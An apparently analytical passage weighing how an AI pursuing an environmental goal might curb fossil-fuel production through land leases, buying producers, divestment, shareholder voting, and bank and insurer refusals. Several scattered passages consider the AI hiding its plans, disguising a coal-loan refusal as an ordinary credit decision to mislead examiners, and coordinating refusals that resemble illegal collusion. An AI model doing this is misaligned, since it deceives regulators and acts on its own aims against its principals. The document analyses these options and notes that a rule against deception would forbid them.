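A 2024 rule briefly offered a partial alternative by allowing the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages about 245 million acres, to lease land for restoring ecosystems or offsetting damage done elsewhere. The BLM's *Rescission of Conservation and Landscape Health Rule* (2026) abolished both kinds of lease from June 2026. The agency argued that the law lets it authorise outsiders only to use, occupy and develop public land, and that conservation is not a use. It also objected that the leases could exclude "productive" activities such as grazing, mining and energy development. Congress has directed the agency to expand coal, oil and gas leasing, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal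 Onshore Extractive Energy Leasing*.

An AI might try to get around these rules by hiding its plans, since the couple lost their leases because they were open about theirs. A rule against harming people would not clearly forbid this, although a rule against deception might. Secrecy would only gain the AI a delay, because leases expire. Buying a mining company would not remove the problem either, because the federal statute in GovInfo's *Assignment or subletting of leases; relinquishment of rights under leases* requires "reasonable diligence" in operating mines as well as wells. If Calder Ridge's coal lay under federal land, the government could cancel the leases of a closed mine and offer them to a rival.

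### The cost of buying the producers

Some coal companies are cheap. Peabody, the largest American coal producer, had a market value of about $2.5 billion at the end of 2024, though it sold more than 100 million tons of coal that year. But much of that coal came from federal land in Wyoming, where the leasing rules apply.

Oil companies cost far more. ExxonMobil alone was worth about $470 billion at the end of 2024, and the seven largest Western oil companies were together worth roughly $1.3 trillion. Buying a whole company also means paying a premium over its share price. When ExxonMobil agreed to buy the American oil producer Pioneer in 2023, it offered 18% more than the share price before news of the deal came out. At that premium, the seven companies would cost about $1.5 trillion. The AI would take on their debts and the cost of cleaning up their wells, but could recover some of the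 money by selling refineries and other businesses. An AI agent would be unlikely to earn anything like this sum in financial markets.

The money would buy only a small part of the industry. The International Energy Agency's *The Oil and Gas Industry in Energy Transitions* (2020) put the seven companies' share at about 15% of the world's oil and gas production and 12% of reserves. If they cut world oil production by 15%, prices would rise by about 20% and consumption would fall by 6.6%, based on the average elasticities from Prest and colleagues. The estimate is rough because the formula is meant for small changes, but it suggests that even the largest takeover in history would leave more than 90% of oil consumption in place.

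Most of the rest is not for sale. The same report found that state-controlled companies account for well over half of world oil and gas production and an even larger share of reserves. Saudi Aramco was worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of 2024, but the Saudi state and its investment fund held more than 97% of the shares. China mines about half of the world's coal, much of it through state-owned companies, and the Indian government owns 63% of Coal India, the country's dominant producer. An AI could not buy control of these companies at any price unless their governments chose to sell, and closing private rivals would increase the state companies' profits.

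An AI could still pay a government to leave its resources alone, as Harstad suggests. Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, in the ground if other countries and donors gave it $3.6 billion. In Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change?* (2012), Harstad called projects like this the best, and perhaps the ideal, way to limit emissions. But Ecuador had received only about $13 million when it abandoned the plan in 2013, and drilling followed. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of voters chose to stop the drilling.

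## Statistical studies of divestment and shareholder pressure

Few investors can afford a whole coal company, let alone an industry, so most can only sell or vote a minority of the shares. In theory voting achieves more, and economists have tested this using share prices, pollution records and news reports. The main difficulty is that investors choose what they own, so a company with green shareholders may have differed from others before they invested.

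### What selling does to share prices

The best-known divestment campaign is the boycott of South Africa under apartheid, in which pension funds and universities sold shares in companies that did business there and legislatures passed laws against such business. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how markets responded to announcements of this pressure and of companies' withdrawals. They found little discernible effect on the value of the companies and banks involved, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They also found weak evidence that institutional investors held more of a company's shares after it withdrew.

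Teoh, Welch and Wazzan attribute the result to the companies' small involvement in South Africa, which meant that the pressure threatened little of their business. That makes the boycott a poor guide to campaigns against coal, since a coal company cannot withdraw from coal and carry on as before. Share prices also don't measure any political effect the boycott had.

Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their formula's prediction that present-day divestment has an effect of 0.44 basis points, using the share index behind the Vanguard FTSE Social Index Fund, the largest social index fund in the world. When a company's ratings move it into or out of the index, funds that track the index have to buy or sell its shares, which should move the price if such trades matter. In Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk called the change "very, very, very small". Powell (2026),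 reviewing this research for investors in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, adds that the estimates were not statistically different from zero and had almost an even chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

The test is therefore weak evidence for the exact figure, though it does count against a large effect. If a share is valued on steady profits at a 6% cost of capital, a rise of 0.44 basis points in that rate lowers its price by only about 0.07%. Many shares move by more than 1% in a day, which would hide so small a change.

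Other researchers have found that polluters' shares earn noticeably higher returns. *Asset Returns as Carbon Taxes*, by Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues, describes the measured "pollution premium" as small but on the order of a few percentage points, which is hundreds of times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. A rise of two percentage points would be enough to stop Calder Ridge's planned mine. But high returns can have causes other than a boycott, which an AI could not change by selling its shares. Investors may demand a higher return from a polluter because a carbon tax could ruin it, and past returns also reflect luck, such as an unexpected rise in the oil price.

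### Why dearer capital can make a dirty firm dirtier

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that if a campaign did raise polluters' cost of capital, the polluters would become dirtier. Their data cover American listed companies from 2002 to 2020. Each year they rank the companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue and call the highest fifth brown and the lowest fifth green. The average brown firm emits more than 250 times as much per dollar of revenue as the average green one.

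The argument turns on when a project pays. A project that will earn C next year, with earnings growing at a rate g, is worth

value = C/(r − g),

where r is the cost of capital. Suppose a cement maker can keep an old kiln that earns a steady $8 million a year, or build a cleaner one that earns $4 million next year and 4% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 8%, both are worth $100 million. At 10%, the old kiln is worth $80 million and the clean one only $67 million, so the company keeps the old one. Green firms face the same arithmetic, but an insurer can do little damage whichever project it picks.

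The data fit this account. When a brown firm's cost of capital rises by one percentage point, its emissions rise by about 6.2 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, while green firms show no clear change. A struggling company might pollute more for other reasons, so in a 2024 version of the paper Hartzmark and Shue looked for changes in the cost of capital that were unrelated to how well the business was doing. One such change came from investor demand for shares that pay dividends, which is unusually high in some years. In those years, brown firms with high dividends could raise money more cheaply, and they cut their emissions by 43 more tonnes per $1 million of revenue than other brown firms did, or about 2.6% of their emissions.

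None of these changes came from a green boycott, which might work differently because it also rewards polluters for reforming. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds had offered little such reward, because they favoured companies with large percentage cuts, which mostly had low emissions to begin with. Travelers, an insurer, emitted about 33,000 tonnes in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. A 1% cut at Martin Marietta would save more than eliminating all of Travelers' emissions.

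An AI could avoid that mistake by promising to buy back the shares of any polluter that made large cuts in its emissions, measured in tonnes. It would also have a different aim from most sustainable investors. Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per dollar of revenue because those investors want the economy to keep producing. They accept that raising the cost of capital for dirty companies is not counterproductive for someone who wants those companies to shrink regardless of lost output, since a large enough increase will eventually close any company.

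A small increase in a firm's cost of capital may still backfire. In a calculation that Powell reports from the 2026 version, a brown firm has sales of $35 billion and emits 1,309 tonnes per $1 million. Investors raise its cost of capital one percentage point above that of a green firm in another industry, and total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. That figure matches an increase of 5 tonnes per $1 million of sales, or 175,000 tonnes, less about 91,000 tonnes saved because the brown firm produces 0.2% less. If its output fell by 0.4%, the overall increase would disappear. Cancelling a mine would reduce a coal company's output by far more than that. The AI risks putting enough financial pressure on Calder Ridge to make it neglect its equipment, but too little to make it stop mining. Hartzmark and Shue cite research in which oil and gas companies in financial distress drilled sooner, at the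 expense of their long-run returns.

The study is also less informative about coal mining than about cement. It counts emissions from a company's own equipment and from the electricity it buys, which leaves out the coal that Calder Ridge's customers burn. It also divides emissions by revenue, so when the coal price falls, a mine's emissions per dollar rise even if nothing at the mine has changed. Hartzmark and Shue find larger effects over five years than over one, so a brief drop in sales doesn't explain the pattern. A long slump in prices could still affect the figures for a company that sells a single commodity.

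### Why ownership is weak evidence of influence

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, are among the biggest shareholders of most large American companies. José Azar, Miguel Duro and colleagues found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021) that the three held most of their private talks with large, high-emitting companies in which they owned substantial stakes. Among companies in MSCI's share indexes, those in which the three owned more tended to have lower emissions afterwards. This association grew stronger in later years, as the managers publicly committed to environmental and social goals.

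We would expect this if the managers had influence, but it could also happen if they had none. Suppose five of ten power companies announce that they will close old coal plants, and a green fund responds by buying 10% of each of those five. Over the next three years, their emissions fall by 20%, while the other five companies' emissions stay the same. The fund's ownership predicts the cuts perfectly, although the fund did not cause them.

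Index funds don't pick companies in this way, which makes the association somewhat more persuasive. But the indexes they follow usually give less weight to a company when a family or a state holds a large block of its shares. Such companies may cut emissions more slowly for reasons unrelated to index funds, and the funds would then appear to have caused the difference.

Some funds select companies without influencing them. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds hold companies that pollute less and have more diverse boards, more satisfied employees and safer workplaces. When an outside shock changed how much money these funds had to invest, the companies did not change their behaviour significantly. The funds also rarely tried to change it through shareholder proposals.

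The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, studied funds that regularly vote against management on social questions. In the raw data, companies in which these funds' stakes grew went on to have more scandals, apparently because the funds were choosing companies whose conduct was already getting worse. When Saint-Jean isolated changes in ownership that had nothing to do with the companies, larger stakes were followed by fewer scandals.

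### Funds that vote against management

Saint-Jean did this by studying what happens when savers suddenly withdraw money from a fund. The fund has to sell shares across its portfolio, so it loses influence over companies for reasons unrelated to them. The study covers 1,995 American mutual funds and 1,910 companies, mostly between 2013 and 2020. It classes a fund as using exit if, other things being equal, it invests more in companies with better social ratings, and as using voice if it supports more than 85% of the social proposals that management opposes. The main outcome is whether the news media reported recent misconduct such as discrimination, fraud or mistreatment of employees.

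When voice funds had to sell 1% of a company's shares, the probability of such a report in any one quarter rose by almost 30% over the following year, from about 2.5% to roughly 3.2%. Sales by exit funds had no effect on average, even though the largest forced sales by either group lowered share prices by about 1%.

Savers might also leave a fund because they expect trouble at the companies it owns. Withdrawals by Natixis, a French bank, provided a cleaner test. Natixis cut its holdings of American funds by almost half after losing more than $300 million in 2018 on bets tied to the South Korean stock market, which had nothing to do with American companies. Among companies whose directors all faced election every year, those most exposed to the withdrawals through voice funds had more scandals over the next year.

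Saint-Jean concludes that managers respond to shareholders' social demands when they personally have something to lose. Voice had a clear effect at companies without staggered boards but none on average at companies with them, where directors serve overlapping three-year terms and only about a third face election in a given year. Even at companies with staggered boards, voice worked better in years when an unusually large share of the directors was up for election. Exit worked only at the quarter of companies where the chief executive's wealth depended most on the share price, and its effect there was still smaller than that of voice.

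A defeat at one company can also worry directors elsewhere. In June 2017 the chairman of SeaWorld, the marine park company, failed to win re-election after years of criticism over its treatment of orcas and disputes about executive pay. He received 47% of the votes, and voice funds cast 99% of theirs against him. Other companies that the same voice funds held shares in had fewer scandals later that year, especially those in the same industry. An AI with holdings in many companies could benefit from this because it would not have to fight every board.

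Winning votes on proposals seems to matter less than being able to threaten directors. Saint-Jean cites earlier findings that most shareholder proposals fail and that companies carry out only about half of the social proposals that pass. In a 2022 draft, Saint-Jean also cites a study in which socially responsible funds tended to support environmental and social proposals when the result was not close, but to withhold support when their votes could have decided it. A voting record can therefore make a fund look more committed than it is.

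The main weakness of Saint-Jean's study for an AI with an environmental goal is that it concerns social conduct. Saint-Jean avoided environmental outcomes partly because they are harder to compare across industries, and notes in the 2022 draft that improving them takes investment and changes to production. In that draft, Saint-Jean also looked for a spillover from social activism to environmental scandals and found none. The effect reported in 2025 also disappeared within about six quarters, probably because other voice funds regained the lost ground.

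*The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2021), by S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma, gives more direct evidence on pollution. It examines a campaign that New York City's pension funds began in 2014 by filing proposals at 75 companies for a right to nominate directors. The funds picked many of the companies because of their carbon emissions. Plants owned by the companies targeted on environmental grounds later released fewer toxic chemicals and less greenhouse gas than comparable plants. The funds did not pick their targets at random, so the companies may also have been under other pressure, but records from individual plants are stronger evidence than company-wide ratings. The plants reduced pollution by spending on controls, without cutting production. Calder Ridge could capture more of the methane that leaks from its mines, but the 20 million tonnes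 of coal it sells would still be burned.

More recent work by Michelle Lowry, Pingle Wang and Kelsey Wei (2026) suggests that the effect of talking to companies depends on which fund does it. According to Powell, they compared ESG funds that held similar shares but differed in how much the manager's fees would grow if a company became more valuable. Analysts at the fund families with more to gain were 54% more likely to raise environmental or social questions on calls with companies, although they still did so on only about one call in ten. After a shock to fund flows in 2016, emissions fell at the companies these funds favoured but did not change significantly at those favoured by other ESG funds. This helps to reconcile Saint-Jean's results with those of Heath and colleagues, who treated responsible funds as one group. But the funds with more to gain expected to profit from their efforts,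 and an investor that wanted a company to earn less would not have that motive.

Some of the evidence on exit is positive too. Saint-Jean's 2022 draft cites two studies, by Nickolay Gantchev and colleagues and by Don Noh and Sangmin Oh, in which companies cut greenhouse gas emissions when a sale by environmentally concerned investors threatened to lower their share price sharply. Like Saint-Jean's result on chief executives' pay, this effect depends on managers' fear of a falling share price and does not require a lasting change in the cost of capital.

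### Polluting plants that change hands

A company under pressure can also improve its record by selling its dirtiest plants. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu (2025) used the government's inventory of toxic releases to follow 1,105 American plants that changed owners in 888 deals between 2000 and 2020. By Powell's account, pollution at these plants did not fall relative to similar plants that stayed with their owners. The study could have detected quite small changes, so its finding is better evidence of no effect than a noisy result would be.

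The sellers still benefited. Their environmental ratings rose sharply, and they became about 5 percentage points less likely to face enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency. Their share prices rose by an average of 2.5% when they announced the deals, and by more for dirtier plants. The buyers tended to face less scrutiny, and many already did business with the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's products. Leakage in these deals was close to 100%, because almost all the pollution continued under the new owner.

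Such sales also weaken any study that measures emissions company by company. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street press a company about its emissions and it sells a power station, its emissions fall but the station keeps running. The association that Azar and colleagues found could partly reflect such sales. An AI that voted for lower emissions at Calder Ridge would have to watch for the board meeting a target by selling a mine to a private company with no green shareholders. The AI might do better to vote against the sale, even though Calder Ridge would then report higher emissions.

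### What a single determined owner could expect

These estimates are discouraging for an AI that wanted to use exit. Suppose it owned 1% of the American stock market, worth several hundred billion dollars, and refused to hold the companies that social indexes screen out. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, it would raise those companies' cost of capital by about 0.2 basis points. Some chief executives might worry about a sudden sale, but only until the AI had sold its shares.

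Voice looks far cheaper, since 1% of Calder Ridge costs $20 million. However, Saint-Jean's estimate doesn't show what the AI would get for that money. If every extra 1% held by voice funds removed 30% of the original risk of a scandal, 4% would push the risk below zero, so the effect must shrink as holdings grow. The funds in the study also had allies. SeaWorld's chairman lost his seat because most of the votes went against him, and directors have less to fear from a lone shareholder with 1% and an unpopular demand. But an AI that never needed to sell could keep up the pressure for decades, and no study has followed a human fund for that long.

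The estimates are least useful for closure, the outcome an AI might want most. The activists in these studies asked for changes that a company could make and still stay in business, such as treating employees better or installing pollution controls. Directors agreed because they wanted to keep their seats. If the AI asked them to close Calder Ridge, they would lose their seats by agreeing, so threatening to vote them out would have little effect. The AI would have to replace them, which takes a majority of the votes cast. A small fund won seats on Exxon's board in 2021 with other shareholders' votes, but it had promised those shareholders a more valuable company.

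## Statistical studies of banks and insurers that stop serving an industry

A mining company's board can refuse a shareholder's demand to close its mines, but it cannot make a bank renew a loan or an insurer renew a policy. When investors sell their shares, the shares pass to new owners, but when a bank doesn't renew a loan, the company has to repay it or find another lender.

A company that loses its bank may find it hard to replace, because a bank that has lent to a company for years knows things about its business that other banks don't. Coal mines and power stations are also expensive, take decades to pay for themselves and depend heavily on loans and bonds that banks provide or arrange. Insurance is even harder to do without, because American coal mines need liability cover to keep their operating permits. An AI that decided who gets loans or cover might therefore achieve more than one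 that sold shares, unless other banks and insurers took the business.

### Banks with coal exit policies

In 2020 Kevin Ball, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, described the company's banking relationships as strong. By 2023 he was saying that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding. Green and Vallee (2024), who quote both remarks in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, examined whether banks' promises to stop financing coal had caused such difficulties. They collected the policies of 82 banks and the loans and bonds of 486 companies that together produce about 75% of the world's coal.

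They scored each policy by the fraction of a standard list of coal deals that it banned. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out only new coal power stations and mountaintop-removal mines, which blast away summits to reach the coal. Barclays scored 0.93 because it also planned to drop companies that earned more than a set share of their revenue from coal. A company's exposure to these policies is

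exposure = Σ w(b) × strength(b),

where w(b) is the share of its 2009–2013 financing that came from bank b. If Calder Ridge got 60% from a bank as strict as Barclays and 40% from one as lenient as MUFG, its exposure would be 0.61. For a rival with the proportions reversed, it would be 0.46. The shares date from before the policies, so a company could not lower its measured exposure by switching banks. Green and Vallee compared companies within the same country and of similar size, so a national carbon tax would not distort the result.

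Green and Vallee found that a company's annual borrowing fell by 20% when its exposure to banks with exit policies rose by one standard deviation. The effect was strongest among small companies and mining companies. Companies did not detectably shift to banks without exit policies, and they did not make up the shortfall by issuing shares.

The policies also affected power stations. After 2015, a coal plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to retire in any given year. For example, if 2% of plants would otherwise have retired in a year, 2.8% would retire instead. Before 2015, exposure did not predict retirement.

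The 2024 draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated the emissions avoided by 2021 at one gigaton (a billion tonnes). This was an upper bound because it ignored emissions from whatever replaced the coal power. The published version gives 0.62 gigatons. The draft also estimated that coal power would have to emit 126 gigatons less by 2050 to meet the goal of keeping warming below 2°C.

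This is the strongest evidence so far that exit can shrink an industry, but it has two weaknesses. Five banks account for 88% of the statistical weight behind the borrowing estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on what happened to those banks' customers. Green and Vallee also lacked equally detailed data on mines, so the retirement result applies to Calder Ridge's customers, not to Calder Ridge itself.

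### Commitments that left emissions unchanged

Other bank policies had much less effect. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) examines policies aimed specifically at mountaintop removal and finds no meaningful change in average lending or mining. Larger banks and those under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev take this as a sign that banks announced the policies under pressure and to look greener.

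Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied broader promises by banks. Their sample covers 2,216 companies from many industries between 2013 and 2018, when some banks joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets emission targets in line with climate science. After a company's bank joined, direct emissions one standard deviation higher meant about 5.5% less total debt. Kacperczyk and Peydró also compared different banks' lending to the same company at the same time. Banks in the initiative were more likely to stay out of a high emitter's loans, but when they did take part in a loan, they did not reduce their share of it.

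The affected companies invested less and shrank, but their emissions did not fall. Their environmental ratings still improved, mainly because they disclosed and communicated more. A company short of credit may put off buying cleaner equipment, like the cement maker in Hartzmark and Shue's argument that keeps its old kiln. The owner of a coal power station has fewer ways to carry on as before, because it must keep paying for maintenance or close the station. An AI in a bank's credit department would therefore probably do more for nature by refusing particular coal projects than by lending less to every heavy emitter.

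### Operation Choke Point

The best evidence that companies can simply change banks comes from Operation Choke Point, a campaign the US Department of Justice began in 2013. The department used subpoenas and the threat of sanctions to make some banks drop customers in legal but disfavoured industries, including payday lending, firearms, tobacco, pornography and online gambling. The official purpose was to prevent fraud, and The Intercept (2017) defended the operation on that ground. Critics in Congress accused officials of enforcing their own moral views, and the department ended the operation in August 2017.

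*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) tracked 5,670 affected companies using confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million. The banks under pressure resembled other banks in size, profitability and previous lending to these industries, so the operation worked almost like a random experiment. The pressured banks cut the credit they offered to small and medium-sized companies by about 10% and closed accounts at nearly twice the previous rate.

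The companies responded by opening accounts with other banks 74% more often than before, and on average their total credit, profits and investment did not change. In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, Billy Xu, one of the economists, compares the operation to turning off one tap while others keep running. Some companies had to accept shorter loans or pledge more collateral. Only small and medium-sized companies that were already deep in debt lost credit overall, and the loss was modest.

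### Why coal companies had fewer alternatives

Coal companies lost a much larger part of their credit market. Banks that later adopted exit policies had provided 60% of the industry's debt financing. If all of them had left completely, the remaining banks would have needed to lend 150% more to fill the gap. If banks with 20% of the lending leave, the others need to lend only 25% more. Small divestment campaigns have little effect in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula for the same reason.

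The loans also differed in size. The median loan in the Choke Point data was about $6 million, which one bank can easily replace. Calder Ridge's $500 million of debt would probably require a group of banks, most of them large, and large banks were the most likely to have exit policies. Choke Point also left the other banks free to take on profitable customers, while activists and investors were pressing banks around the world to leave coal. Sachdeva and colleagues say it is unclear what would have happened if officials had targeted every regulated bank at once.

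Even then, some companies could have borrowed from nonbank lenders. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2023) studied how banks responded to cap-and-trade policy, which limits total emissions and makes polluters hold permits. High emitters got shorter and more expensive loans, and nonbank lenders took a larger part in those loans. These effects were concentrated among private companies, which also have no listed shares for an investor to sell.

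An AI that controlled one bank's lending would be in much the same position as the US government was in Operation Choke Point. It would have more leverage if many banks used it to make credit decisions, because a company it turned down at one bank would also be turned down at the others.

### Insurers that dropped coal mines

Insurers began to leave coal at about the same time as banks. In July 2019 Chubb became the first American insurer to limit its coal business, according to Axios' *Energy transition prompts more insurers to back away from coal* (2019). The effects were hard to measure because insurance contracts are private. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) instead uses certificates that mines file with state regulators, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The records cover 698 mines in nine states, which produced 79% of American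 coal between 2014 and mid-2024.

Twelve of the 56 insurance groups covering these mines adopted a coal policy. Compared with the other groups, they cut the number of mines they insured by 16% on average. Carradori and colleagues also compared insurers of the same mine, so that a decline in the mine itself could not explain the result. After an insurer adopted a policy, its chance of covering a given mine fell by 12.7 percentage points, from an average of 41%. Insurers were less willing to drop workers' compensation than general liability cover, which pays for injuries and damage to outsiders.

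Other insurers replaced about 64% of the withdrawn relationships, so leakage was 64%. Mines that started the period with an insurer that later adopted a policy became 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned. The average abandonment rate was 11%. Losing one such insurer's cover raised a mine's probability of abandonment by about 6 points, averaged over mines that did and did not replace it. The increase was about 12 points when the loss reduced the mine's total number of insurers.

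The effect was no larger at mines with poor safety records and, if anything, was stronger where coal prices were higher. This suggests that the insurers were not simply reacting to signs that these mines were dangerous or failing. Carradori and colleagues conclude that even a partial loss of cover can close a mine that would otherwise have survived. The evidence on production at the mines that stayed open is too noisy to show a clear fall.

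This evidence is more promising for an AI with an environmental goal than the evidence on shares. A typical mine has only about two insurers at a time, so an AI that chose one insurer's clients would have considerable influence over each mine among them. Restricting coal coverage would also cost the insurer little, since total premiums did not change after insurers adopted such restrictions, and the small falls in profits and share prices were not statistically significant. Miners would bear much more of the cost. However, the study counts closed mines rather than coal burned, and other mines would replace part of the lost output.

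### State laws against financial boycotts

Politicians in coal, oil and gas states responded by penalising the banks. In September 2021 Texas barred its cities and other local governments from doing business with banks that restrict funding for oil and gas or firearms companies. Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments* reported that 17 states had proposed or passed laws against dealing with ESG-minded financial firms. Supporters argue that such laws protect industries a state's economy depends on.

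*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) measured what the Texas laws cost the state's borrowers. Five of the largest underwriters, the banks that buy new bonds from a city and resell them to investors, left the state rather than change their policies. The five had handled about 35% of the debt in this market, according to Knowledge at Wharton. With fewer banks competing, more cities negotiated a price with a single bank instead of holding an auction. Quartz reported that borrowing costs rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for cities that had relied on the departed banks. That increase adds $410,000 a year on a $100 million bond.

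Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas cities would pay an extra $303–532 million in interest on $32 billion of bonds. Local taxpayers, who had no part in the banks' policies, would ultimately pay it. The estimate uses only the first eight months of data, so it cannot show whether new banks later moved in and reduced the cost. But it shows that a government may accept substantial losses to punish a boycott, and an AI would have to expect that response to a boycott of its own.

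### Federal pressure and the end of the banking alliance

The federal government later took up the same cause. Executive Order 14331 (2025) directs bank regulators to prevent "debanking", which means refusing people or companies services because of their beliefs or lawful business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then reviewed the nine largest. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes the results, published that October. Between 2020 and September 2025, all nine had policies that may have limited access to services in this way, and the restricted industries included coal mining, coal power, and oil and gas exploration.

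The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has stopped examining banks for reputation risk, the danger that a customer will damage a bank's public image. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said that banks need not serve everyone but should judge each customer by objective, risk-based criteria. As of October 2026, the OCC was still considering further rule changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised action. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that such action could test the limits of the bureau's authority.

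Gould argued that banks had restricted coal because they feared protests and bad publicity, not financial losses. Kacperczyk and Peydró's finding that borrowers' risk does not explain the lending cuts gives this argument some support. An AI that refused Calder Ridge a loan to save a forest would be doing what the OCC objects to. The AI could record the refusal as an ordinary credit decision, and an examiner might struggle to disprove this because coal loans can be risky, but a rule against deception would forbid such a record. The OCC has no power over insurers, which the states regulate.

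Banks have also lost their main forum for acting together. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 with United Nations backing, asked its members to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), but many left after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. The remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025, but its guidance remains available to individual banks.

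The closure may have had little direct effect on lending, because Kacperczyk and Peydró cite research that found only limited changes after banks joined. The antitrust allegation is a bigger obstacle for an AI. Banks' refusals affected coal most when many large lenders refused at once, but the more closely an AI coordinated such refusals, the more they would resemble an illegal agreement between competitors. The lending data in these studies end in 2021 or earlier, and the insurance data end in mid-2024, so none of the estimates covers the period since the US government turned against such policies.

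## Two cases of investor pressure on fossil fuel producers: Exxon and the Texas coal suit

Shareholders who act together can face the same antitrust charge as banks. Thirteen American states have accused BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of breaking antitrust law by pressing coal companies to mine less. Yet in 2021 the same three fund managers voted for candidates from a tiny investment firm, which won three seats on the board of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company. The firm had persuaded them mainly with arguments about profit.

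### How a tiny fund won three seats on Exxon's board

The firm, Engine No. 1, announced its formation on 1 December 2020 and within a week said it would put forward four candidates for Exxon's 12-member board. According to Sharfman's *The Illusion of Success* (2021), its Exxon shares were worth less than $40 million, or about 0.02% of the company, and it had $30 million to spend on the campaign. A 10% rise in Exxon's share price would have earned the firm at most $4 million. Activist hedge funds usually buy 5–10% of a company so that their gains can cover their costs.

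Exxon was an unusually vulnerable target. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) recounts that its market value had halved since 2010 while its net debt had risen from $8 billion to $63 billion. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was investing in oil and gas projects that needed an oil price above $87 a barrel to be profitable, whereas its rivals could break even at $47–60. If climate policy reduced demand, Exxon's reserves would be among the first to become unprofitable. Engine No. 1 also pointed out that none of the independent directors had worked in the oil and gas industry, which left them poorly placed to challenge management's plans.

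Harstad's coalition would pay owners to leave barely profitable reserves in the ground. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon's shareholders would be better off leaving such reserves there even without payment.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together controlled about 21% of Exxon's shares and, because only 72% of shares were voted, almost 30% of the votes. BlackRock and Vanguard had supported fewer than 5% of shareholders' ESG proposals between 2015 and 2019, so Charlie Penner, who led Engine No. 1's environmental campaign, presented climate change as a business risk that a weak board had ignored. He held more than 100 meetings with large shareholders. Exxon responded by appointing three new directors, which satisfied the hedge fund D.E. Shaw but not the large pension funds that supported Engine No. 1.

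BlackRock voted for three of Engine No. 1's four candidates, and Vanguard and State Street for two each. The third winner, Alexander Karsner, finished about 73 million votes ahead of the losing candidate with the most votes. Engine No. 1 owned only about a million shares, too few to change the result. It found the candidates, paid for the campaign and gave other shareholders a reason to vote for them.

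Those shareholders were selective about which candidates and proposals they supported. Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refining company, received 1.43 billion votes, while Anders Runevad, the former head of a wind turbine maker, lost with 295 million. None of the three big managers supported Runevad. At the same meeting, a proposal for a "greenwashing audit" won 5.4% of the vote, but one for a report on Exxon's climate lobbying won 64.2%. Van Wert concludes that climate proposals did much better when investors could treat them as questions of governance.

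### What Exxon did afterwards

By its own figures, Exxon increased production from the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024 and 4.7 million in 2025. Much of the increase came from buying Pioneer, whose wells would have produced oil under any owner, but Exxon also expanded its own fields, notably off Guyana. As of late 2025, it planned to produce about 5.5 million barrels a day by 2030.

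Investment rose too, from about $17 billion in 2021 to about $28 billion in 2024, still below the $31 billion of 2019. Engine No. 1 had asked for spending restraint, but the new directors cannot take credit for the lower level, because Exxon had announced a cut of $10 billion a year in November 2020, before Engine No. 1 existed.

In January 2022 Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, and it has since reported lower emissions per barrel produced. The goal excludes emissions from burning the oil and gas Exxon sells, which make up most of the total. Exxon also raised its planned spending on low-carbon projects well above the $3 billion over five years that Engine No. 1 had criticised, but in December 2025 it cut the plan for 2025–2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

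Sharfman had called the victory an illusion within months of the vote. In this account, Engine No. 1 gave Exxon neither a plan for improving its returns nor specific advice on moving from oil to clean energy, and the only clear benefit was publicity for Engine No. 1's own investment funds. Sharfman also called the campaign a "deadly distraction" from climate policy, which is a job for governments. It was too early then to know what the new directors would do. Exxon's later growth supports the criticism on oil production, though nobody can say how much Exxon would have produced under its old board.

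The financial argument had also weakened. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for months, and a field that needed $87 became profitable. Shareholders who had opposed such projects because they lost money no longer had that reason. An AI that had used the same argument to protect the places where Exxon drills would then have lost most of its allies, even though the drilling did as much damage as before.

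### The theory behind the Texas coal suit

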